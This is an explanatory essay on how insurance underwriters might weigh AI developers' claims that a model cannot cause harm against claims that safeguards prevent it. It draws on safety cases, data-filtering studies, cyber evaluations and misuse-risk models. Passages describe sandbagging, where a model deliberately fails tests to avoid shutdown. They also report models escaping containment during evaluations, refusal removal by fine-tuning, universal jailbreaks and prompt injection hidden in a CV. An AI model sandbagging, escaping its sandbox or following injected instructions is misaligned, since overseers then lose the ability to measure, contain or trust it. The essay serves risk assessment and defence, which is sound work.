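# How underwriters might judge claims that an AI model cannot do something

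## What is an underwriter being asked to believe?

Insurers have begun selling cover for losses caused by AI, and also withdrawing it. Before selling cover, an underwriter (the person or firm that decides whether to insure a risk, on what terms and at what price) must judge how likely the AI system is to do harm. Much of the information comes from the company that wants the cover, and companies describe an AI model's safety in two different ways.

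Suppose an underwriter worries that someone will use a developer's model, which writes software, to break into a hospital's network. The developer might answer that the model cannot do this, or that it will not be allowed to. The first answer is an inability claim, meaning that the model lacks the capability even when someone tries hard to bring it out. The second is a safeguard claim, meaning that the model has the capability, or may have it, but something prevents its harmful use. That could be training to refuse such requests, a filter on inputs and outputs, monitoring of users, or a limit on who gets access.

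The hospital is safe from this model if either claim is true, but the claims can fail in different ways, and that matters to an insurer. If the model really lacks a capability, an attacker gains nothing by getting past the filter. If only a safeguard stands in the way, the claim can become false from one day to the next because an attacker finds a new trick or an employee switches something off, and the full capability is then available. But an inability claim is harder to establish, since a failed attempt in testing may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. If the claim turns out to be wrong, there is also less to fall back on, because a developer who sincerely believes that a model cannot do something has little reason to build defences against it.

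Sometimes a developer can make only one of the two claims. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own, and at first restricted access so that defenders could patch their systems. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) recount the episode in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a blueprint for AI insurance. Anthropic could hardly tell an underwriter that its model was unable to cause that kind of harm. It could only describe who would get the model and what would stop them from misusing it.

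### How a premium is built

An insurer sets a premium by first estimating the expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability over the policy period. In an invented example, a firm runs an AI agent, a system that plans and acts with little supervision. The underwriter considers two possible losses this year: an ordinary blunder costing $200,000, with a probability of 10 per cent, and a disaster costing $20 million, with a probability of 0.1 per cent. Each contributes $20,000, so the expected loss is $40,000. The insurer then adds a loading to cover uncertainty, capital, expenses and profit. If the loading is $20,000, the premium is $60,000.

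Now the firm tells the underwriter that the disaster cannot happen, because the model lacks the capability. An underwriter who fully believes this can remove half the expected loss. If the firm instead offers a safeguard that would stop nine such disasters in ten, the disaster's share falls from $20,000 to $2,000. The loading would change too because, as Trout and colleagues point out, more variable losses force an insurer to hold much more capital for the same expected loss. The $20,000 that comes from a rare disaster is therefore more expensive to cover than the $20,000 that comes from frequent blunders. This makes a credible claim about the disaster worth more than the $20,000 it removes from the expected loss, and a false claim correspondingly more damaging.

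An underwriter who doubts the claim can also use a limit or an exclusion. A limit is the most an insurer will pay under a policy. With a $5 million limit, the disaster adds only $5,000 to the insurer's expected loss, and the firm or the people hurt bear the other $15 million. An exclusion removes a named kind of loss from cover, so the underwriter doesn't have to judge the claim.

Two problems arise because the buyer knows more about its system than the insurer does. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. The firm in the example might let its filters go out of date. Adverse selection is the tendency of buyers who know they are riskier to buy more cover when the price is set for the average buyer. If every firm pays $60,000, those with well-run systems will find the price too high and drop out, leaving the insurer with the riskier firms.

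The last term is accumulation, meaning many insured losses arising from one cause. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system on a production line, which could pass an entire defective run before anyone noticed, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one. Losses can also accumulate across companies, because many of them depend on the same few model providers.

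### Two meanings of "incapable"

An AI model can be called incapable because it fails at the job someone bought it for. Air Canada's customer service chatbot invented a refund policy that the airline had to honour. This kind of incapability causes losses and can raise a premium. Insurers already cover some of these losses; Munich Re, for example, backs guarantees of a model's performance. A model can also be called incapable because it lacks the power to cause a particular harm. This second kind is a reason to expect no loss, so it can lower a premium.

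Trout and colleagues address the first sense in a footnote. They leave "capability failures" out of their list of the ways agents go wrong because, they argue, firms do not deploy agents that are truly unable to do a task, so the category holds little interest for insurers. Insurers worry about the unreliable agent, which succeeds often enough for a firm to deploy it and then fails in front of a customer.

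That seems right, but the reasoning does not extend to harmful capabilities. Nobody keeps a customer service agent off the market because it cannot design a pathogen. Firms deploy such agents widely, and they are comfortable doing so partly because they assume the agents lack that ability. If the assumption turns out to be false, the model will already be in wide use. The footnote concerns a different kind of inability, so it does not show that insurers have no use for evidence about what models cannot do.

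### Who is making the claim

The strength of a claim also depends on who makes it. The model developer, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, trains the underlying model. Another firm, which Trout and colleagues call a downstream developer, builds a product on that model, as Cursor does for programming and Harvey for legal work. The deployer, such as a bank or a hospital group, uses the product in its own business.

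The model developer is best placed to claim that a model cannot do something, since it can test the model with the safeguards off. A firm that builds on the model inherits this claim and can accidentally make it false by adding tools or training the model further. The firm can, however, vouch for its own product's safeguards.

Deployers often say that an agent cannot do something when they mean that it lacks permission. "Our agent cannot move money" usually means that nobody has given the agent access to the payment system. It could move money with the right permission, so this is a safeguard claim. It may still be a good one, because an underwriter can inspect permissions. Trout and colleagues describe a "rule of two", under which an agent should have at most two of three powers: to process untrusted input, to read non-public data, and to communicate externally or make material changes inside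 the firm. An agent restricted in this way may still run on a very capable model.

The firm that bears the loss is often not the one that could support an inability claim. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months, and other model developers offer comparable terms, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Developers do indemnify customers against intellectual property claims, but the cap still applies to wrongful death, discrimination or an AI-driven cyberattack. The deployer therefore applies for insurance with a claim about the model that it took on trust. AXA XL's generative AI cover, launched in October 2024, is for companies that develop or deploy their own models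 and excludes those that use a third party's service such as ChatGPT. According to CSIS, insurers generally make such distinctions because an underwriter can verify far more when the insured controls the model.

### The market in late 2026

Most insurance for AI losses is silent cover, meaning cover under a policy that never mentions AI and was not priced for it. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026. That number can only be rough, and the lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells explicit AI cover. But insurers' own accounts are consistent with it. A 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 people in the London market found that underwriters collect little data on AI use and cannot always tell whether a client uses AI at all. Under silent cover, nobody has put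 either kind of claim to the underwriter.

Insurers' first response has been to secure the right to exclude AI from their policies. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a Verisk subsidiary whose forms are the basis for most American general liability policies, introduced optional exclusions. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes two narrower forms, one for personal and advertising injury alone and one for injury and damage under products liability cover. The insurer W.R. Berkley went further and filed an exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation alone could be enough for a policyholder to lose cover.

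By April 2026 state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests for AI exclusions, and CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for them during the year. Insurers do not have to use the exclusions once they are approved. AIG has said that it has no current plans to use its own, and Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Jergler in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Lam defends exclusions on the grounds that without them an underwriter might decline a client entirely. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, thinks broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty". A developer with good evidence about its model can also object that these exclusions depend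 on whether AI was involved in the loss, regardless of what the model could or could not do.

Affirmative cover, which names AI losses and carries a price for them, is growing from a small base:

- Armilla AI, a specialist backed by syndicates at Lloyd's, covers underperformance, false outputs and regulatory violations, up to $25 million per client.
- AIUC writes up to $50 million per client for AI agents and ties its cover to an audit against its own standard.
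- Testudo, which began underwriting in January 2026, covers mid-sized and large companies against lawsuits over their use of generative AI.
- Cowbell will sell a policy to American businesses from January 2027. It responds when an AI tool exceeds its authorised scope, acts without a required approval or produces unsafe output, among other events, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026).
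- Coalition, a cyber insurer, argues against separate AI policies and in December 2026 announced additions to its existing ones. Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026) lists liability for false AI output and stolen access to AI accounts among the losses they cover.

Trout and colleagues judge the current limits to be one or two orders of magnitude below what the largest corporate deployments will need.

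How much AI risk insurers appear to cover depends on which products are counted. CSIS reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, that sets 14 categories of AI risk against eight standard lines of corporate insurance; 90 of its 112 cells read "excluded". In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 products, existing lines and exclusions, and found that 52.7 per cent of insurers' visible positions were affirmative. They treat this figure as an upper bound because it includes specialist insurers and assumes that marketing material is accurate. The Geneva Association table is probably the better guide to the cover an ordinary company already has.

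For model developers, the sums are larger and the gap is wider. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025, in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks with help from the broker Aon. One person familiar with the policy told the newspaper that the true figure was much lower, so $300 million is best treated as a reported ceiling. Anthropic's copyright settlement alone came to $1.5 billion, and its insurance did not pay for all of it. Anthropic's prospectus also warns investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity, according to Sellers (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

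No insurer appears to publish a price for an inability claim. Leung and colleagues describe none of their 26 entries as setting one, though their catalogue draws only on public material and could miss such a term in a privately negotiated policy. Affirmative insurers ask about things closer to safeguards and reliability. Beazley's underwriters require applicants for cover to answer structured questions about AI governance, and several of Cowbell's triggers are failures of control. Insurers have more difficulty getting evidence about capability. CSIS cites a June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which concluded that restricted releases and saturated public benchmarks had left the market unable to evaluate frontier models, so that insurers must "price uncertainty rather than risk".

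## What evidence shows that a model cannot do something?

If insurers cannot judge frontier models from public benchmarks, as Gallagher Re concluded, developers will have to supply better evidence. One option is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Companies in aviation and nuclear power already write them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to AI and describes what a developer would have to show before claiming that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out the argument in detail for cyberattacks. An underwriter told that a model could not break into a hospital's network needs the same argument, although the template was not written for insurers.

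### The steps of the argument

The developer lists the ways someone could do harm with the model and chooses easier, harmless tasks to stand in for them. It then tries at least as hard as a real user would to make the model succeed. If the model still fails, the developer argues that the model will keep failing for as long as it is in use. Each step depends on an assumption that may be wrong.

A developer can list the routes by which a model could lead to harm and test whether the model helps with them. Goemans and colleagues describe a route as a combination of an attacker, a method and a target. For the hospital, one route might be a person with no technical training who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in the hospital's software. Nobody can test every combination, so the developer concentrates on the routes that demand the least skill. If the model can't help with those, it probably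 can't help with anything harder. This assumes that the developer has found the easiest routes, but it may miss some because governments keep some attack methods secret and a route that is hard for people may be easy for a model. The developer also can't test for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. For those, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring and a plan to take the model offline, but they admit that the harm could come too quickly and that a developer has strong reasons not to withdraw a product.

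Testers cannot let a model attack a real hospital, but they can give it capture-the-flag challenges, in which it must break into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. They assume that a model that fails these would also fail at the real attack. To set a pass mark, the developer needs to know how people score without the model. In the cyber template, the claim is that a novice using the model does no better than a novice without it, and in particular does not reach the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The scores can mislead if the exercises test skills one at a time and the danger comes from combining them. Goemans and colleagues also warn that a developer eager to release a model has an incentive to pick tasks the model fails.

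A model's failure at a task is stronger evidence of inability when testers have tried hard to bring out the most the model can do, an effort called elicitation. They can improve the prompts, add tools such as a web browser, allow more computing time, or build scaffolding, which is software that helps a model work through a long task. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Clymer and colleagues regarded fine-tuning on human demonstrations as the best available test in 2024. If a model still fails a task after training on worked solutions, that is strong evidence that it can't do the task, at least by the methods demonstrated.

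How hard testers need to try depends on the attacker. A few good prompts may match what a novice could do, but a claim about criminal gangs or governments requires much more effort. A government might have a private database of software flaws that would be far better training material than anything the developer has. People who invent better scaffolding may also keep it secret.

If a model fails every time, the underwriter should first ask how badly it failed, and then the statistical question of how many failures would support a given probability. Clymer and colleagues recommend testing easier versions of the task to establish a margin of safety. A model that makes no progress on the simplest version is more reassuring than one that fails at the last stage of the hardest.

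A model may also fail a test it could have passed. Researchers call this sandbagging when it is deliberate, and it might happen if a high score would lead to the model being shut down. Sandbagging is worse for the argument than careless testing, which more effort can correct. If a model is sandbagging, its failures are no longer evidence of inability, and repeating the test a thousand times adds little because the model has the same reason to fail each time. Fine-tuning is a partial check, since it trains the model towards the right answer regardless of what it would otherwise have done. Clymer and colleagues caution that a sufficiently advanced system might resist fine-tuning too.

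Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of 2024 could sandbag, and considered the problem less relevant to misuse by people. Those models are now long out of date. Their view of misuse seems too relaxed if a model can tell a test from ordinary use, because a criminal might then get performance that the testers never saw.

The final assumption is that the failure will last, meaning that nothing will improve the model enough to matter while it is in use. Users may train it further, someone may invent better scaffolding, or the model may learn from its own work. A developer can leave a margin of safety and watch for such changes, but watching only helps if the developer can still withdraw the model. Once the model's weights (the numbers set by training) are published, anyone who has downloaded a copy can keep it.

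Clymer and colleagues rate this kind of evidence as practical and potentially strong, but they do not expect it to work for very capable systems. An AI that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities. As models improve, developers will therefore probably be able to make fewer inability claims honestly. Inability arguments also don't give underwriters a probability. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative standard, "no unacceptable cyber risk", because they thought nobody could yet measure risk reliably enough to use a numerical one.

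### Three reasons a model might lack an ability

The simplest reason to believe that a model cannot do something is that it is too weak. Clymer and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. This is easy to check when a model falls far short of the ability in question, but the argument tends not to hold for the next model. Customers pay developers for more capable models, and a model that gets better at writing software will probably also get better at finding flaws in it.

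A developer can instead try to keep one kind of knowledge out of an otherwise capable model, either by filtering the training data or by removing it from the model afterwards. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), on 550 billion tokens (fragments of text). For some of the models, they first filtered out documents related to biological threats. They flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious keywords. The strictest filter dropped every flagged document, which came to 8 or 9 per cent of the total. A milder filter had a small classifier review some of the flagged documents first. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

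The team measured the result with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Choosing the longest of the four answers was right 46 per cent of the time on the original test, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on the remaining questions, with no visible loss of ability in other subjects.

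The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning it. They withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models treated with the best removal methods. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo removal, even without an attacker. A client that trains a bought model on ordinary company documents might also undo it.

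Filtering has limits as well. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many; each of their attacks took about 17 hours on two specialised chips. They suspect that good training material would be harder to get than computing time, since the dataset they used had cost its makers over $200,000. The filtered models also answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, and none of the defences in the study withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. An underwriter can therefore infer little from a claim based on filtering about what a model with a search engine can do, although a person with a search engine could often find the same passage.

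Later work has strengthened the case for keeping knowledge out of a model during training instead of removing it afterward. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in and filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute. With whole documents filtered out, the difference was only about 30 times. When they fine-tuned the models on medical text, the best filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model as one that had "unlearned" medicine after training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained a model against medical knowledge while it was learning everything else. At 1 billion parameters, recovering the knowledge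 took over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone.

These models are small, and medicine is a large, distinct subject. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, which is encouraging, but frontier models are far bigger than any in these experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Developers of specialised biological models already rely on filtering. For example, Evo 2's training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Yet according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), nobody had tested how well this safeguard resists tampering in such models. Filtering probably protects less against hacking,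 because a model needs much of the same knowledge to write good software.

### What happens when the developer plays the attacker

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Testing the model as released would have shown little about what others could turn it into, so before the release OpenAI researchers tried to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They imagined an attacker with expert staff, strong training infrastructure and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

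Researchers first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero and left its abilities intact. On written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it would not answer. After the extra training, it scored higher than human experts. Someone who tested only the released model might have concluded that it could not answer the questions, when a safeguard was stopping it.

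For biology, the team also trained gpt-oss to search the web and gave it specialist data. It still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's own four tests and lower on the rest. In cybersecurity, training on 264 capture-the-flag challenges made little difference. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of five simulated networks without hints, though the researchers expected that a human professional could complete all five. Most of the failures happened mainly because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too early on approaches that were working, rather than because it lacked security knowledge.

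OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model would, for instance, give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its safety advisers concluded that the maliciously trained gpt-oss did not reach High either. An underwriter would find this much more useful than a list of refused requests because it specifies an attacker, a budget and a point of comparison, but it is still a lower bound on what the model could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used limited training data and simple scaffolding, and did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. That filtering was light and had achieved little anyway, since it roughly halved the text from several biology datasets and gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a comparable model without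 that reduction.

The cybersecurity finding was soon out of date. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that every model they had evaluated was meaningfully below the "High" level. In 2026, before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the level above High. A model reaches Critical if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

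### How quickly a claim can expire

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by having them attack simulated company networks. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The network in that test was small and weakly defended, so AISI built harder ones in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

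AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Neither Astra model had human help. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

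The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. So the result does not show that a member of the public could use Astra to break into a real company. But easy conditions are right for testing a claim that a model cannot do something, because a failure under them is stronger evidence of inability.

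GPT-5.6 Sol's failures looked like solid evidence that it could not do this task, but other results suggested that it fell only slightly short. The AI security firm Irregular tests models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved 17 per cent of the challenges rated Hard, and that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite. A developer could truthfully report that result today, but an underwriter would be unwise to rely on it for the next model.

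Even the people who design these tests have trouble predicting how long models will keep failing them. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer". AISI also tracks the length, in human working time, of the cyber tasks that frontier models can complete reliably. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then outpaced that too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a one-year policy, the length would grow nearly threefold at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. A policy that began on 1 January 2026 would have started before any model had completed The Last Ones, and would still have been running when two models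 beat Zero Energy.

### One fixed model, its successors and its tools

Astra's success did not make the claim about GPT-5.6 Sol false. The earlier result still stands if Sol's weights and tools stay the same, but it is not evidence about the successor. A policy that covers "the developer's models" could therefore come to cover a model with no evidence for the claim, even if there was evidence for the model it first covered.

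How much this matters depends on whom the insurer covers. An insurer of OpenAI's liability for GPT-5.6 Sol can consider that model alone. The hospital's cyber insurer has to consider the most capable model that any attacker can get, so evidence that one particular model is harmless is of little use to it. After the Zero Energy result, the National Cyber Security Centre said that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

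The model behind a product name can change. AISI later tested a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and beat an industrial control network that no model had beaten before, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. A company that rents a model may not know that it has changed. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that suppliers can update a model without the customer's control, so the customer cannot assume it is still running the system it assessed.

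Tools can change what a model can do without changing its weights, as happened when the filtered models could read material left out of their training. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, suggest allowing for such gains in advance. In their illustration, the developer assumes a year of expected improvements in prompting and scaffolding, plus further training with a tenth of the computing used in the original training. Once real improvements exceed that allowance, the developer must make a new case. Underwriters could use the same approach, though a year's allowance based on the cyber forecasts of November 2025 would have been too small.

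### Wording the claim

"Our model cannot carry out cyberattacks" is too vague to insure. The underwriter needs to know which version the claim covers, what task it failed, which tools it had, how hard the testers tried, and how long the developer expects the result to hold. With invented figures, a usable claim might read:

> Version 4.1 of the model, identified by the attached digital fingerprint, failed to take control of the test network in all 50 attempts. Testers switched off its safeguards and gave it a web browser, a command line and the listed security tools. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 worked examples and allowed $500 of computing for each attempt. The developer expects that, until 30 June 2027, anyone who spends less than $1 million improving this version will still be unable to get it to take control of the network. The claim ends earlier if the developer changes the weights or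 adds an unlisted tool.

The first three sentences describe a test, and an outsider with enough access could check them. The fourth is a forecast of what other people will manage to do with the model, and it accounts for most of the insurer's risk. An underwriter who doubts the forecast can ask for an earlier end date or a new test halfway through the policy.

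## How does a claim about safeguards differ?

Once tests show that a model could help someone cause serious harm, its developer can no longer claim inability and must argue instead that safeguards reduce the risk enough. Several AI companies released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. That uncertainty was enough to end the inability claim, without proof that the models were dangerous.

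Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through the replacement argument for an imaginary developer that runs an AI assistant on its own servers. They measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, then estimate how many people would make that effort and how much harm they would do.

### From testers' hours to expected harm

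The developer first sets a threshold for the maximum expected harm it will accept from releasing the model, measured, for example, in deaths per year or dollars. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of the work, explains that a developer can't use a measure of how well safeguards perform to decide whether to release a model until someone decides what level is good enough. Developers that describe risk in words, as OpenAI does with "High" and "Critical", would have to turn those words into numbers. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues don't propose a number for the threshold.

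The developer must also say whom the safeguards are meant to stop. In the example, this is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the person spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The argument doesn't cover governments or well-funded gangs, so an insurer that would also have to pay for their attacks needs a separate argument.

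The imaginary developer trains its model to refuse harmful requests and filters both requests and answers. It checks customers' identities, so that someone it bans will struggle to open a new account, and it retrains the model and filters every 24 hours on newly discovered attacks. It then pays a group of testers, called a red team, to try to get past these safeguards and obtain useful answers to harmful requests written by experts. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. For each tester, it plots a curve of requests answered against time spent. Bans would keep interrupting the work, so testers keep their accounts and the developer adds a time penalty, based on a separate test of how long it takes to get around a ban.

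Testers who don't try hard will make the safeguards look good. The red team therefore earns bonuses for getting past them and owns no shares in the developer. Its members can also search the internet for known attacks or buy them on black markets, as a real user might.

To turn the testers' time into harm, the developer uses a formula:

> Expected annual harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts each year and *D* is the average damage from a successful one. The function *p(t)* gives the chance that an attempt succeeds if someone spends time *t* on it, and *f(t)* describes how much time people are willing to spend. The developer calculates the harm with the safeguarded assistant available, then again with no assistant at all, and subtracts the second figure from the first. (The published equation for the second case contains the success curve for an unrestricted assistant,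 apparently a misprint.)

The safeguards change only the success curve. If *u* is the curve for an unrestricted assistant and *s* the curve for the safeguarded one, then:

> s(r/Q + E(r)) = u(r/Q)

A novice with the unrestricted assistant makes *Q* requests per week, so *r* requests take *r/Q* weeks. *E(r)* is the extra time needed to get those requests past the safeguards. After that extra time, the novice has the same chance of success as with the unrestricted assistant, so in this model safeguards work by making people give up.

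In an invented example, novices make 20 attempts a year and each success costs $50 million. With an unrestricted assistant, someone who gets 100 answers over ten weeks has a 5 per cent chance of success, and anyone who stops earlier has none. If 40 per cent of people would keep going for ten weeks, the expected harm is $20 million a year. The red team finds that the safeguards add 15 weeks. If only 5 per cent of people would keep going for 25 weeks, the expected harm falls to $2.5 million. Without any assistant, reaching the same chance of success takes 40 weeks and 1 per cent of people would last that long, so the expected harm is $0.5 million. The safeguarded assistant therefore adds $2 million a year to the expected harm, compared with $19.5 million for the unrestricted one.

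The red team measured only one of those numbers, the 15 weeks. Experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage, people's persistence and the chance of success without AI. They also estimate how much the unrestricted assistant would help, using capability tests as a guide. If 15 per cent of people, rather than 5 per cent, would persist for 25 weeks, the assistant adds $7 million a year with the same red-team result. Good data on how long would-be attackers would persist seems hard to get.

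Expert judgment also supports much of the rest of the argument, including the claims that the test requests resemble real ones and that the model's simplifications err on the side of caution. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues call the model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is generally more helpful than having none. That seems right for an underwriter, because the model produces an expected annual loss and shows which guess matters most, while the cyber inability template ended with a qualitative standard. An insurer would still have to replace *D*, the harm to society, with the part of that harm a policy would pay.

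### After release

Safeguards can become less effective even if the developer changes nothing, because many more people start looking for ways around them. The red team therefore keeps working after release. If its results suggest that the risk will exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues checked whether a month is fast enough by simulating the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a method that makes the model answer any harmful request as if it had no safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because a novice needs a long time to complete an attempt. They call the one-month limit arbitrary.

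Those three months are of little use to the hospital's insurer. GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, beat Zero Energy in as little as five hours, so an attacker who found a jailbreak for such a model could finish long before a monthly deadline. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make for harms that happen quickly or need only a few requests, and they leave the fast harms as an open question. Their simulation also assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts, though a widely shared one probably would.

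Real safeguards vary a great deal in strength. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes universal jailbreaks for every system the institute tested. It also compares the safeguards against biological misuse on two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack on the first model, but the second took over 7 hours and required a new attack. That is a big improvement, but 7 hours is not much to add to a project that lasts weeks. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack, but the novice may not have to if an expert posts one online. Biology is also among the best-defended areas, and AISI often found it much easier to get other kinds of harmful request past the safeguards.

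The research organisation FAR.AI now measures the effort in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four leading models by how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. An underwriter can compare that cost directly with an attacker's budget, such as the novice's $30,000.

### Guarantees and detectors

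Refusal training and filters make misuse less likely to succeed, but a clever enough attacker may get past them. Other safeguards rule out an action whatever the model produces. Trout and colleagues illustrate the difference with defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it for interview.

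One defence against malicious instructions hidden in a document is a detector that looks for suspicious text. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that an attacker can reword such instructions in endless ways, and that a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. A design called CaMeL instead works out which actions to take from the user's request alone and keeps that plan separate from anything it reads later, so text in a CV, for example, can't add a new action. Trout and colleagues describe this as a deterministic guarantee and want underwriters to price it differently from a detector.

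David C also recommends limits that don't rely on the model's judgment. For example, a model handling material from someone should have no more privileges than that person. A hospital's agent should have no access to patient records while it reads a stranger's email.

Such a guarantee covers only the restricted actions. If the recruiter's system is allowed to score candidates, hidden text might still cause it to give a high score. The guarantee also depends on someone setting up the restrictions correctly. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in 2026, models under test at both Anthropic and OpenAI got outside environments meant to contain them. An underwriter should therefore check both the system's design and how it was installed.

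Limited permissions, a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), restricted tools and customer vetting are all safeguards, however strong they are, because the model keeps the capability. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues also count removing dangerous knowledge as a safeguard. But if the removal works, the model can't do the task, so an underwriter should treat a claim of removal as an inability claim and ask for the tests that inability claims require.

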